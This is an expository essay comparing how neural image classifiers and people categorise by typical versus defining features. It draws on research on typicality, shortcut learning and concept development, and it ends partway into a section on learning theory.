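# Whether neural classifiers learn typical or defining features of concepts

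## Typical features, defining features and what a classifier is trained to do

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, drawings or numerals, into categories. A training procedure shapes its sorting rule from a large collection of examples labelled with the right answers, and the finished program can score well on new examples without anyone knowing what the rule is. Two different rules may both do well. For triangles, one rule could check for what makes a shape a triangle, which is three straight sides that close up, while another could check for what triangles usually look like, such as the nearly equilateral shape in a schoolbook. Psychologists were studying both ways of categorising in people decades before image classifiers became common, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

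### How a classifier gets its rule

A neural network consists of units stacked in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. For an image, the first inputs are the pixel values, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Before training, the weights and the answers are close to random. Training runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After enough rounds, the network gets most of the training examples right.

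A network might classify its training pictures correctly by memorising them. Engineers therefore usually split their data at random, train on one part and hold the other back as a test set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that random splitting makes the two parts samples from the same distribution, so they contain the same kinds of picture in roughly the same proportions. A high score on the test set rules out plain memorising, but it doesn't show which rule the network applies, because every rule that works on that mixture of pictures gets the same score.

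Nothing in this procedure mentions a definition. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the point with a model that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds: it receives images and labels, and no information about what defines either group. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes the target of training as a conditional probability, the probability of each label given the input. If every mistake costs the same, the best possible predictor simply names the most probable label. Any feature that helps to estimate that probability is useful to such a predictor, whether it defines the category or only tends to accompany it. (Why the training data may leave the choice between them open is a matter for learning theory.)

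### Defining features and typical features

The idea that concepts have defining features is the older of the two, and goes back to Aristotle. Smith and Medin (1981) set it out in *The Classical View* as a theory of how people represent concepts. A feature is necessary if every member of the category has it. A set of features is jointly sufficient if anything that has all of them is a member. Their example is the square, which is a closed figure with four sides, equal sides and equal angles. Each of these four features is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

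Smith and Medin use "defining" only for features that every member must have. This is slightly too narrow, because some categories have either-or conditions. A strike in baseball, for example, may be called or swinging. Neither is necessary, but the rules still determine what counts as a strike. A defining feature is therefore better understood as any property included in the conditions that determine membership. A typical feature is a property that most members have but that membership does not require, such as flying for birds.

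A feature's frequency does not determine whether it is typical or defining. Smith and Medin imagine a world in which no bachelor wears a wedding band. Not wearing one would then be as common among bachelors as being unmarried, yet a bachelor who put one on would still be a bachelor. Someone who knows what "bachelor" means can tell the two features apart, but a network trained on examples from that world has only their frequencies to learn from, and among bachelors these are equal.

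Smith, Shoben and Rips built both kinds of feature into a model of human judgement in 1974. The feature-comparison model, which Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, restate and defend, concerns how people decide whether a sentence such as "a robin is a bird" is true. The features attached to a word range from those essential to the concept down to those that are only "characteristic", the psychologists' word for typical. For "bird", being animate and feathered are defining, while being of a certain size is characteristic. The decision has two stages:

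1. The person compares all the features of the two terms, without regard to kind, and gets an overall similarity. If it is very high (robin and bird) or very low (pencil and bird), the answer follows at once.
2. If the similarity is middling (penguin and bird, or bat and bird), a slower check follows, and it looks only at the more defining features.

Shoben and colleagues call the first stage heuristic. It is quick but can be wrong when the matching features are mostly characteristic ones. The model explains why people confirm membership faster for typical members than for atypical ones, because a robin can pass on similarity alone while a chicken needs the second check. In these terms, the question about networks is whether a trained classifier contains something that performs the second check or is a very refined version of the first stage.

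### Typicality and family resemblance

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to rate typicality on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor fit, or not a member at all). To explain the idea, they told participants that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which one they would rather own.

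They wanted to know what typicality ratings depend on. Their hypothesis borrowed Wittgenstein's notion of family resemblance, in which each member of a category shares something with another member, but few or no elements are common to all of them, as in the series AB, BC, CD, DE. They took 20 members from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). They then had 400 students list the attributes of individual items, with a minute and a half for each item. An attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, so scores ran from 1 to 20, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. The ranking by family resemblance correlated with the ranking by typicality at between 0.84 (vegetables) and 0.94 (weapons).

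Hardly any attribute held for all 20 members of a category. Four of the categories had one such attribute and the other two had none. For fruit it was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. But the most typical members shared many attributes. The five most typical vehicles had 36 in common and the five least typical had 2; for fruit the counts were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has common features, even when they cannot name one without a counterexample, because they are thinking of the best examples.

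The study measured correlations between existing words and existing habits of thought, so it cannot show on its own that shared attributes cause typicality. The pattern also held for pictures. In six more specific categories, with 15 pictures each, the correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. This matters for image classifiers because a photograph collection made up mostly of typical members will have many features that nearly all the members share and that no definition mentions.

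Rosch and Mervis also connect family resemblance to cue validity, the probability of a category given a cue. This is how often the cue occurs with the category, divided by how often it occurs across all the relevant categories. Freiesleben's conditional probability is the same kind of quantity, computed from the whole input instead of one cue. So the features that make an item a good example for people also tend to be useful to a classifier, at least where it can detect them.

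### Three sorts of category

The question of whether a classifier has learned a category's defining features is clear for some categories but confused for others, depending on what determines the label and whether that information is in the input.

Whether something is a triangle or an odd number can be determined from the input alone. A drawing shows whether a figure has three straight sides that close, and the last digit of an ordinary numeral shows whether the number is odd, so a classifier could in principle be right every time. If it rejects a thin, lopsided triangle, the classifier's rule is wrong, because the picture contained all the information it needed. People who know these definitions well make the same kind of error, which is one reason to take triangles seriously as a test case.

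The label for a tumour often depends on a fact outside the input. A pathologist decides whether the growth is malignant by examining a biopsy, but the classifier receives only a scan. The same is true of species if common ancestry defines them, since a photograph does not show ancestors. In these cases, a classifier can learn only correlates of the deciding fact. Some are closely related to it, such as the ragged edge that an invasive growth produces, and others are only remotely related, such as the make of the scanner. It is therefore sensible to ask which correlates the classifier uses and how reliable they are. A mistake is also weaker evidence that the classifier has learned the wrong features, because two scans may look alike although the biopsies differ, and no rule that uses only the scans could get both right.

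Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, expects classifiers to have particular trouble with categories that people base on rules or theories, such as the one that groups dolphins with mammals rather than fish. He thinks a classifier is likely to generalise badly unless it is trained specifically to handle such cases. His claim comes from a commentary, not an experiment, but one would expect this problem when an animal's appearance doesn't match its ancestry.

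Games and chairs have no agreed definition. Smith and Medin review Wittgenstein's argument about games. Competition between teams cannot be necessary, because solitaire is a game, and neither can having a winner, because ring-around-a-rosy has none. Amusement doesn't define games either, since professional footballers may not be amused, and whistling is amusing but isn't a game. Smith and Medin argue that this shows only that nobody has found the defining features yet, and that people may have looked for visible features where abstract or functional ones were needed. Their reply is fair, but it helps the theory more than it helps an image classifier. If a chair is defined as something made for sitting on, the definition depends on the maker's purpose, and chairs, like the tumours, belong to the categories whose labels depend on a fact outside the image.

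If nobody has defined a concept, a classifier may have only typical features to learn. The labels record what people call things, and Mueller points out that a classifier's categories show the graded structure of human ones partly because humans drew up the labels. A network that classifies a beanbag as a chair with low confidence has not missed the defining feature, because nobody has specified one. A tester can only compare the cases the network is unsure about with those people are unsure about.

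These sorts of category are not sharply separated. Smith and Medin note that a tomato is a fruit by a technical definition (it has seeds) and a vegetable by a common one (its role in a meal). A picture of a tomato may therefore belong to a category with a definition or to one without, depending on who labeled it.

### Four kinds of test item

If a category has conditions that determine membership, an item may or may not meet them, and it may or may not have the typical features, so there are four possible combinations.

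| | Has the typical features | Lacks the typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the category | Typical member: near-equilateral triangle; robin | Atypical member: thin scalene triangle; penguin |
| Does not belong | Look-alike non-member: near-equilateral figure with an open corner; bat | Ordinary non-member: circle; pencil |

Typical and defining features lead to the same answer for typical members of a category and for ordinary non-members. They lead to opposite answers for atypical members and look-alike non-members, which together make up the conflict items. For the category "bird", a penguin is an atypical member and a bat is a look-alike non-member, and the feature-comparison model needs its second stage for both.

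Suppose a test set contains 950 near-equilateral triangles, 50 thin scalene triangles (with three sides of different lengths), 950 ordinary non-triangles and 50 near-equilateral figures with an open corner. A classifier that checks the definition of a triangle gets all 2,000 right. Another classifier checks only whether a figure is enough like an equilateral triangle. It correctly accepts the 950 near-equilateral triangles and rejects the 950 ordinary non-triangles, but it wrongly rejects the 50 thin triangles and accepts the 50 open figures. It still gets 1,900 out of 2,000 right, or 95%, and many people would say that a classifier with that score knows what a triangle is.

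The second classifier's score can fall sharply without any change to the classifier, because it depends on how common conflict items are in the test. If a fraction *c* of the test items are conflict items, the classifier scores 1 − *c*. It therefore scores 50% if the four cells are of equal size, and 0% on the conflict items alone.

A classifier that relies on likeness to an equilateral triangle can get either thin scalene triangles or near-equilateral figures with a small gap right, but no threshold gets both right. This follows if the open figures resemble an equilateral triangle more closely than the thin triangles do, and circles and similar shapes resemble it least. A threshold loose enough to accept the thin triangles can still reject circles, but it must also accept the open figures. A threshold strict enough to reject the open figures also rejects the thin triangles.

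| Test set | Checks the definition | Checks likeness | Checks likeness, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50 / 950 / 50 | 100% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Four equal cells | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Conflict items only, half of each kind | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last column shows why the two conflict cells need separate scores. The classifier here gets 50% on conflict items because it accepts every thin triangle and every open figure. Guessing would give about the same score, and so would answering "triangle" to everything. A score near zero is in a way more informative, because it comes from something that systematically leads to wrong answers rather than from guessing.

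Real networks will seldom follow either rule purely. A network that checks the definition but errs at random on one item in twenty also scores 95% on the first test set. It scores about 95% on the conflict items too, so a tester could use those items to distinguish it from the likeness checker.

### Shortcuts, and how they differ from typical features

Much of the research on what classifiers rely on uses a different term, "shortcut", which Geirhos and colleagues define as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution but fails when conditions change. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes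 appeared in other positions, because it classified them by position instead of shape. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have passed a test on pictures with the original layout.

By this definition the likeness checker for triangles follows a shortcut, because it scores 95% on the usual mixture but 50% once the mixture changes. Typical features and shortcuts overlap only partly. Many of the best-known shortcuts have nothing to do with the object. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise cows away from grassland, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and did well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A typical feature is often part of the object, as wings are part of a bird, and so stays with it when the setting changes.

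This affects which images a test needs. A photograph of a horned, patchy cow on a beach will expose a network that relies on grass, but not one that relies on horns and a patchy hide. A photograph of a plain, hornless cow in a meadow will expose the second network but not the first.

Texture can be both a typical and a defining feature. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Skin texture belongs to the animal and is normally a good cue, but the mistake is treating this one attribute as if it were the whole definition.

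Freiesleben sorts the possibilities more finely. A network that separates sweaters from shoes might use definitional features, such as shape; likely cues that people also use, such as shoelaces; likely cues that people do not use, such as fine texture patterns; or spurious features peculiar to the dataset, such as a background. The second and third groups are typical features as the term is used here. Grass in pictures of cows does not fit this scheme neatly, because cows stand on grass outside the dataset too. A distinction from Steinmann and colleagues suits this case better. They call a correlation world-induced if it exists outside the dataset, like the one between waterbirds and water, and sampling-induced if the way the pictures were collected created it, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. One could call grass a typical feature of photographs of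 cows rather than of cows themselves.

Whether relying on a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the intended task. Steinmann and colleagues define a shortcut as reliance on features that are not relevant to the task. They add that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. When a category has no agreed definition, a classifier's designers may intend it to use typical features, in which case using them is not a shortcut.

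Researchers have not settled on one definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three in use: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. The same feature can meet one definition and not another. A rule that identifies cats by fur alone fails on a hairless cat, so fur meets the first definition, but it is hard to say it meets the second, since being a cat causes the fur.

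Their own proposal uses pairs of items to compare the feature under suspicion, α, with a rival feature, β. For each set of pairs, *S* is the rate at which the classifier gives both items the same answer, minus the rate at which they actually have the same label. *S*<sub>α</sub> uses pairs that differ in α and agree in β, and *S*<sub>β</sub> uses pairs that agree in α and differ in β. The shortcut bias is (*S*<sub>β</sub> − *S*<sub>α</sub>)/2.

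For the triangles, let α be likeness to an equilateral triangle and β be whether a figure meets the definition of a triangle. A near-equilateral triangle and a thin scalene one differ only in α. The classifier that checks likeness classifies them differently although their labels match, so *S*<sub>α</sub> = 0 − 1 = −1. A near-equilateral triangle and an open figure that resembles it differ only in β. The same classifier gives them the same answer although their labels differ, so *S*<sub>β</sub> = 1 − 0 = 1, and the bias is 1, the maximum. For the classifier that checks the definition, *S*<sub>α</sub>, *S*<sub>β</sub> and the bias are all 0. Unlike the test score, these results don't depend on the sizes of the four cells, provided none is empty.

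The measure suits triangles because the drawing contains a feature that always matches the label. Li and colleagues call this a core feature and assume for most of their analysis that the task has one. When two scans look identical but have different biopsy results, they contain no such feature, and nobody has yet found one for games.

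## Experiments on people: knowing a definition and still being swayed by typicality

Most adults can say what makes a number odd or a shape a triangle, so psychologists can test whether people who know a definition also use it to classify things. Several of these experiments can be adapted to networks with little change, because they use items whose appearance conflicts with the category they belong to. They also show how well people classify such items, which provides a baseline for judging claims that a network lacks a concept that people have.

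### Graded ratings for odd and even numbers

If a concept were only a definition, everything that met the definition would count equally. But people rate a robin as a better bird than a penguin. Critics of the classical theory, which treats concepts as definitions, conclude that people cannot have in mind a list of conditions that both birds meet. *The typicality effect in basic needs* (Pölzler and Hannikainen, 2022) reports that typicality research gave rise to some of the most pressing objections to the classical theory.

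In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) gave people the usual typicality tasks using categories that have definitions. They used four categories from earlier research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four supposedly well-defined ones (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In the first experiment, people rated some items as better examples than others in both kinds of category. In the second, they confirmed membership faster for the better examples, again in both kinds. In the third, the researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, then had them do the rating task. These participants judged "odd number" and the others like it to be well defined, but still rated some members as better examples than others.

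*Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* reports that people rated 2, 4, 8 and 1,000 as much "evener" than 34 or 106, although 2 divides all of them exactly.

Armstrong and her colleagues concluded that something was wrong with inferring from graded ratings that a concept lacks a definition, not that "odd number" lacks one. A result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Let *G* be graded ratings, *D* the hypothesis that a concept has a definition and *F* the hypothesis that it has only a family resemblance structure. The strength of the evidence for *F* over *D* depends on the ratio P(*G* | *F*) / P(*G* | *D*). If people give graded ratings whether or not there is a definition, the ratio is close to 1 and the ratings are almost no help in deciding between the hypotheses. For the same reason, the experiments don't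 show that "fruit" has a hidden definition.

Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory to explain the results, which separates a concept from the procedure people use to identify its instances. An example from Hampton (1998), *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, fits this distinction. Being a grandmother depends only on being female and the mother of a parent, while being a typical grandmother depends on white hair, a rocking chair and baking cookies. The typical features help people pick out grandmothers but don't determine who is one. The dual theory's two parts resemble the two stages of the feature-comparison model.

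*Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* raises a fairly obvious objection. It is absurd to ask how even 34 is, so people may answer a more sensible question instead, such as how common the number is or how easy it is to calculate with. If so, their ratings don't measure membership in the category of even numbers.

Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, tried to separate judgments of typicality from judgments of membership. He explained the difference to 19 students and had them rate both for the same items, on a scale from 1 to 7 with an absolute "not at all" below it and an absolute "completely" above it. His all-or-none control was the category "female", tested with items such as a waitress and a househusband. For this category, about 80% of the membership ratings were absolute, compared with 46%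 of the typicality ratings. The students therefore treated the two questions differently, but about a fifth of their membership ratings were still not absolute, and Kalish could not rule out that typicality had influenced the answers.

### Mistakes by people who can state the rule

A person can think 400 is a better even number than 798 and still classify both correctly. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, tested whether people also misclassify such items, and found that educated adults often said that scalene triangles were not triangles and that some classified 798 as odd. These errors occurred with and without time limits, at different levels of education, and among people who could fully state the conditions for membership.

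Lupyan ran 13 variations of the experiments with 1,117 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*. Thirty-five were undergraduates, and he recruited the rest, adults in the United States and India, through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Most answers were right, and the mistakes came from what the magazine calls a sizeable minority. To rule out more mundane explanations, Lupyan added time pressure in some versions, wrote the numbers as words in others, and coloured individual digits differently in others. He also accounted for inattention and misperception. When he asked people about their mistakes, only one admitted slipping up. Others told him that some numbers are more even than others, or that equilateral triangles are the most "trianglest".

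Barncard (2013), in *Even or odd*, describes a third task, about a contest open only to grandmothers in which every eligible contestant had the same chance of winning. People tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with a newborn grandchild. This is weaker evidence than the triangle task, because nobody had to say that the younger woman was not a grandmother, and participants might only have had a feeling about who wins contests. Still, the people who thought some even numbers were more even than others were also the ones likely to make such distinctions in other tasks, which is harder to explain if the errors had a separate cause in each task.

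Scalene triangles test only one of the two conflicts between definition and typicality, the case where a member of the category looks atypical. A full test would also include non-members that look typical, such as open figures that resemble triangles. With numbers, one item can test both conflicts. Since every whole number is either odd or even, 798 is both an atypical even number and a look-alike of the odd numbers.

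It is less clear what makes 798 a poor even number. It has two odd digits before the 8, whereas 400 has none. In *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account*, Heubner, Cipora and colleagues (2018) timed English, German and Polish speakers as they judged spoken two-digit numbers. Response times depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, as in 73 or 48, or mixed, as in 32 or 45, even after the researchers controlled for number size and word frequency. Other properties, such as appearing in the multiplication tables, also affected response times, and the pattern varied between languages. People could therefore misjudge 798 partly because the neighbouring digits interfere, which is closer to a shortcut than to a sense of what good even numbers are like. Heubner and her colleagues measured mainly speed, so their results don't show how much of the error Lupyan found is due to this interference.

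Lupyan's own explanation is that the mind never fully strips away the irrelevant details of an input. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) describes a person's representation of a number in terms that suit a neural network. The representation includes the number's size, its position and even the colour of the ink, and deciding whether the number is even means mapping all of this to one side of a boundary. A number like 798 lies nearer the boundary than 400 does, so people occasionally judge it to be odd.

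Suppose, using invented figures, that the mapping has normally distributed errors, and that 400 lies three standard deviations from the boundary between even and odd while 798 lies one. Then 400 lands on the wrong side about 0.1% of the time and 798 about 16%. A person who knows the rule would usually classify both numbers correctly, but most of their mistakes would be on 798, the less typical even number. If someone called 798 odd every time, noise alone would not explain it, and that person's mapping would have to place 798 on the wrong side even without noise. A tester can distinguish the two cases by asking the same question more than once.

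### A new rule and a familiar example

People learned about triangles and even numbers years before the experiments, from examples as well as definitions, and nobody controlled which examples they saw. Allen and Brooks (1991), in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, avoided this problem by inventing the categories. They told participants how to sort drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Participants practised on a small set of animals and then classified new ones.

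An animal in the practice set with an angular body, spots and short legs has two of the three features, so it is a builder. A new animal with the same body and legs but no spots has only one of the features, which makes it a digger, but it looks almost exactly like a builder the participant has already seen. Other new animals were just as similar to a practised animal from their own category, so the rule and the resemblance led to the same answer.

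People were slower and made more mistakes when the rule and an animal's similarity to an earlier example pointed to different answers. They had a short rule that gave a clear answer for every animal, yet similarity still affected what they did. The similarity was to a particular animal rather than to an average builder, so researchers call this kind of effect exemplar-based. An advantage over Lupyan's method is that the experimenters chose which animals people practised on, so they could predict which new ones would cause trouble. A researcher who controls a network's training set can do the same.

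### Children who change their minds about uncles

These results do not mean that people can judge only by typical features. In *A Characteristic-to-Defining Shift in the Development of Word Meaning*, Keil and Batterman (1984) tested children from kindergarten to fourth grade, roughly five to ten years old, with pairs of short stories. One story in each pair described something with the characteristic features of a category but not the defining ones, and the other did the reverse. After each story, the experimenter asked whether the thing could be, for example, an uncle, and why.

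| Word | Looks right but does not belong | Looks wrong but belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncle | A man of the father's age who visits and brings presents but is no relation | The mother's two-year-old brother |
| Robber | A mean man with a gun who takes a television that the parents said he could have | A friendly woman who hugs the child and then takes the toilet without permission |
| Island | A warm place with palm trees and water on all sides but one | Land with apartment buildings and snow, and water all round |

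These are the two conflict cells, and each pair has one story in each. The younger children tended to accept the first kind of story and reject the second, saying that the friendly visitor was an uncle and that a two-year-old could not be one. Older children tended to do the opposite. Pairing the stories guards against a bias toward saying yes, because a child who said yes to everything would get only one story in each pair right.

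The change came at different ages for different words. This suggests that children learn more about one subject at a time, rather than switching from one general way of thinking to another.

Hampton argues that developmental results like these do not show that the older children have acquired a rule. What they know about the category could have changed without the form of that knowledge changing. They could still be judging similarity, but giving more weight to deeper features.

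A small model illustrates the objection. Let *d* be 1 if an item has the defining feature and 0 if not, and let *c* be the same for the characteristic features. Suppose a child accepts the item when *w<sub>d</sub>d* + *w<sub>c</sub>c* reaches a threshold *t*, where both weights are positive. The toddler uncle scores *w<sub>d</sub>* and the friendly visitor scores *w<sub>c</sub>*. A younger child, with *w<sub>c</sub>* ≥ *t* > *w<sub>d</sub>*, gets both wrong. An older child, with *w<sub>d</sub>* ≥ *t* > *w<sub>c</sub>*, gets both right. The two children weight the features differently, but both compute a weighted sum. The stories can therefore show which feature decides the answer, but not whether the child reached it by checking a rule. This matters little for a classifier, since a network that weights the defining feature heavily enough will sort the items correctly whether or not we call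 that checking a rule.

### Changing the animal

Keil (1989) also put appearance and nature into conflict by changing an animal partway through a story. In a version based on Keil's, which Kalish reprints, doctors perform an operation to paint black and white stripes on a horse. They also cut off its mane and train it to stop neighing and to live in the wilds of Africa, until it looks just like a zebra. Keil found that younger children often accept that the animal has become a zebra, while older ones say that it is still a horse. With man-made objects, such as a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder, children of all ages tended to accept the change. This makes sense if they think an object's purpose determines what it is. It also shows that the older children were not just refusing to believe in transformations.

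Rips (1989) tested adults and wanted to show something stronger, that membership does not depend on similarity at all, or at least not on the kind that typicality ratings measure. Hampton explains that if people accept an item whenever it is similar enough to the typical member, they should never be less likely to accept a more typical item than a less typical one. A clear reversal of this pattern would rule out the similarity account.

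Rips asked people to think of a round object whose diameter was halfway between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. The study used several such pairs, each with one category of nearly fixed size, like quarters, and one of variable size, like pizzas. One group said which category the object belonged to, another which it was more typical of, and a third which it was more similar to. In the first group, 63% put the object in the variable category, but in the third, 69% found it more similar to the fixed category. Typicality judgments were about evenly split, with 54% favoring the fixed category.

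Hampton does not think this result shows that people categorize by more than similarity. Smith and Sloman (1994) found the split between similarity and membership only when people thought aloud while deciding. Even if the split is real, different thresholds could explain it. Suppose the object's similarity is 0.6 to a quarter and 0.5 to a pizza. If the threshold for membership is 0.8 for quarters and 0.3 for pizzas, the object is more similar to a quarter but still counts as a pizza. People know that coins hardly vary and pizzas do, so they could set a higher threshold for quarters.

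In Rips's other study, a creature with a bird-like form changes into one with an insect-like form. When hazardous chemicals caused the change, people judged the creature to be more similar to an insect, and more typical of one, but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of the life cycle, they judged the young form to be more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Thresholds do not explain these results, because both versions use the same categories and differ only in the cause of the change. Hampton objects that each participant gave all three answers for the same story at the same time, and may have felt that the experimenter did not want the same answer three times.

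Hampton's own evidence suggests the opposite. In 1995 he told adults about an animal born to two zebras that was fed a special diet as it grew and now looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange when special growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon. On the face of it, these adults did worse than Keil's older children.

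The stories differ, though. An operation on a grown horse doesn't change its insides, whereas a diet during development might change the animal more deeply, and Hampton allows that his participants may have thought so. He also suggests that they may not have been using "zebra" as the name of a species. Kalish got a similar result. His students were more willing to give in-between ratings to transformed animals than to the items for "female", and the difference was larger for deep changes, like those of a fish hatched in irradiated water, than for the painted horse. People seem to give origin a good deal of weight but to let enough contrary evidence outweigh it.

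### Where typicality and membership part

The transformed animals are strange cases, so how people classify them may not show much about how they sort ordinary things. Hampton therefore went back to data on ordinary items that McCloskey and Glucksberg had published in 1978. In *Natural categories*, 30 Princeton students decided whether items belonged to categories, and 24 others rated how typical the items were. Using separate groups avoids the problem with Rips's second study, because no student had a reason to make the two answers differ.

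Hampton found that the chance that people would count an item as a member of a category mostly followed its typicality along a threshold curve. The chance was low for untypical items, high for typical ones, and rose in between. The exceptions were systematic. Some came from unfamiliar items, which people rated as less typical because they knew little about them. Others came from items loosely associated with the category in ways that had nothing to do with belonging to it. In the rest, looking like a member tended to raise an item's typicality, while having the right underlying nature tended to raise the chance that people would count it as a member.

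When people sort everyday things, they usually behave as if a single measure of likeness were enough, but they depart from it when a thing's appearance and nature disagree. A test made of robins, chairs and apples would hardly reveal that information about a thing's nature plays any part. The same holds for a network, and a good way to test whether it uses such information is to look for the reversal Rips sought. For triangles, that means accepting thin scalene ones while rejecting near-equilateral figures with a gap, which no likeness threshold can do.

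Hampton's work also gives a reason for caution, because he allows similarity to cover hidden and abstract features, such as parentage or function, as well as appearance. With enough freedom to choose the features and their weights, a similarity account can fit almost any pattern of answers. Anyone who claims that a classifier relies on similarity therefore has to specify which features the similarity is based on, or no test could count against the claim.

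### Concepts with no definition to shift to

Keil and Batterman needed words for which they could write both stories, such as "uncle" and "island". Many words do not allow this. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, observes that people usually cannot give a rule that settles membership in an everyday category, and that linguists who look for one mostly find the search unrewarding. A child learning such a concept has no definition to move towards, and may just learn more and better typical features with age.

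Answers about borderline items are also unstable. When McCloskey and Glucksberg asked participants the same questions again some weeks later, people changed their answers about items of low typicality as much as 25% of the time. These included familiar items (is a woman an animal?) as well as obscure ones (is euglena an animal?), so ignorance of the item can't fully explain the changes.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson does not accept that this makes the concepts themselves vague. He holds that words have precise meanings, which speakers only partly grasp. On his view, people disagree about what counts as a chair for the same sort of reason they disagree about which of two rivers is longer. If he is right, the missing definitions exist, but a classifier still can't be tested against them because nobody can locate the boundaries they set.

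Some of the vagueness may come from switching between definitions. When Kalish asked 20 other students whether two people could legitimately disagree about what a strange animal was, 42% allowed it for a lizard and 20% for a dog. In pilot work, many of those who allowed disagreement explained that the two people might be using different criteria, such as biology and appearance. Each criterion could be strict. A tester should therefore specify which criterion applies, and tell participants, before counting an answer as a mistake.

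Fewer concepts have clear definitions than it may seem. Hampton concedes that prototype theory does not cover triangles, prime numbers and kinship terms, but adds the linguist George Lakoff's point that the word "mother" was not made for cases in which one woman supplies the genetic material, another gives birth and a third brings up the child. If "mother" is a matter of degree, so is "grandmother", since a grandmother is the mother of a parent.

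### What a fair comparison with a network needs

A classifier usually gives a score between 0 and 1 for each category. A lower score for thin triangles doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned what triangles typically look like rather than what defines them, because Armstrong and her colleagues found that people who know a definition can still be swayed by typicality. The following scores for "triangle" are made up, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes.

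| Item | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Thin scalene triangle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Near-equilateral figure with a gap | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Circle | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Networks A and B both have a strong typicality effect, but A makes no mistakes, while B gets both conflict items wrong. Network C scores the two real triangles almost equally, as a network that used the definition would, but it also accepts the open figure. Comparing only the first two rows would make C look the best of the three, although only A sorts every item correctly.

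The scores are still useful for comparing the two kinds of conflict item. One measure is how often a randomly chosen thin triangle scores higher than a randomly chosen open figure. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold, and a network whose scores depend only on likeness to an equilateral triangle will do very badly on it.

If a network rejects 12% of thin scalene triangles, it falls short of the definition, but so did Lupyan's participants. To claim that people understand triangles and the network does not, researchers would need people's answers to the same pictures, with similar instructions. A network that made exactly the same mistakes as people would recognise triangles as well as they do, but it would still fall short of the definition and rely partly on typical features.

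People's typicality errors can also enter a network's training data through the labels. Many of Lupyan's participants came from Mechanical Turk, where the makers of large image collections have also recruited people to label pictures. If labellers reject some scalene triangles, the training data contain that mistake, and a network that reproduces it has learned the labels correctly. For categories with a definition, the labels should come from the definition, for example by having a program draw the figures.

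Unlike an ordinary image classifier, people can state a definition even when they fail to apply it. Armstrong's participants said outright that being odd is all-or-nothing, and Lupyan's could state the rule they had just broken. An image classifier outputs only scores, so if it contains information about whether a figure is closed but doesn't use it, the scores alone won't reveal this.

Language models can answer questions in words, so they can be compared more closely with people. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) includes the Wason selection task, in which someone chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. One rule was that cards with a French word must have a positive number, and the cards showed "chapeau", "sombrero", 4 and −1. The right choice is "chapeau" and −1, since only these could break the rule. Human accuracy on the task was low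 overall, so it would have been wrong to use perfect rule-following as the baseline for the models. The researchers also compared accuracy rule by rule and found no significant relationship between which rules people got right and which the models got right, perhaps because people got so few right.

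## Learning theory: why the training data may not settle which feature is learned

If a classifier's training examples fit both a rule based on typical features and a rule based on defining ones, the training procedure determines which rule it learns. Learning theorists have worked out how it does so in some very simple networks.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose every triangle in a training set is nearly equilateral, and nothing else in the set looks like an equilateral triangle. Then a rule based on the definition of a triangle labels every example correctly, and so do a rule based on resemblance to an equilateral triangle, a rule that requires both properties, and a rule that accepts either. The four rules disagree only about figures with one property but not the other, such as thin triangles or nearly equilateral outlines with a gap. The training set has no such figures,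 so the rules would fit equally well even with a million more examples of the same kind.

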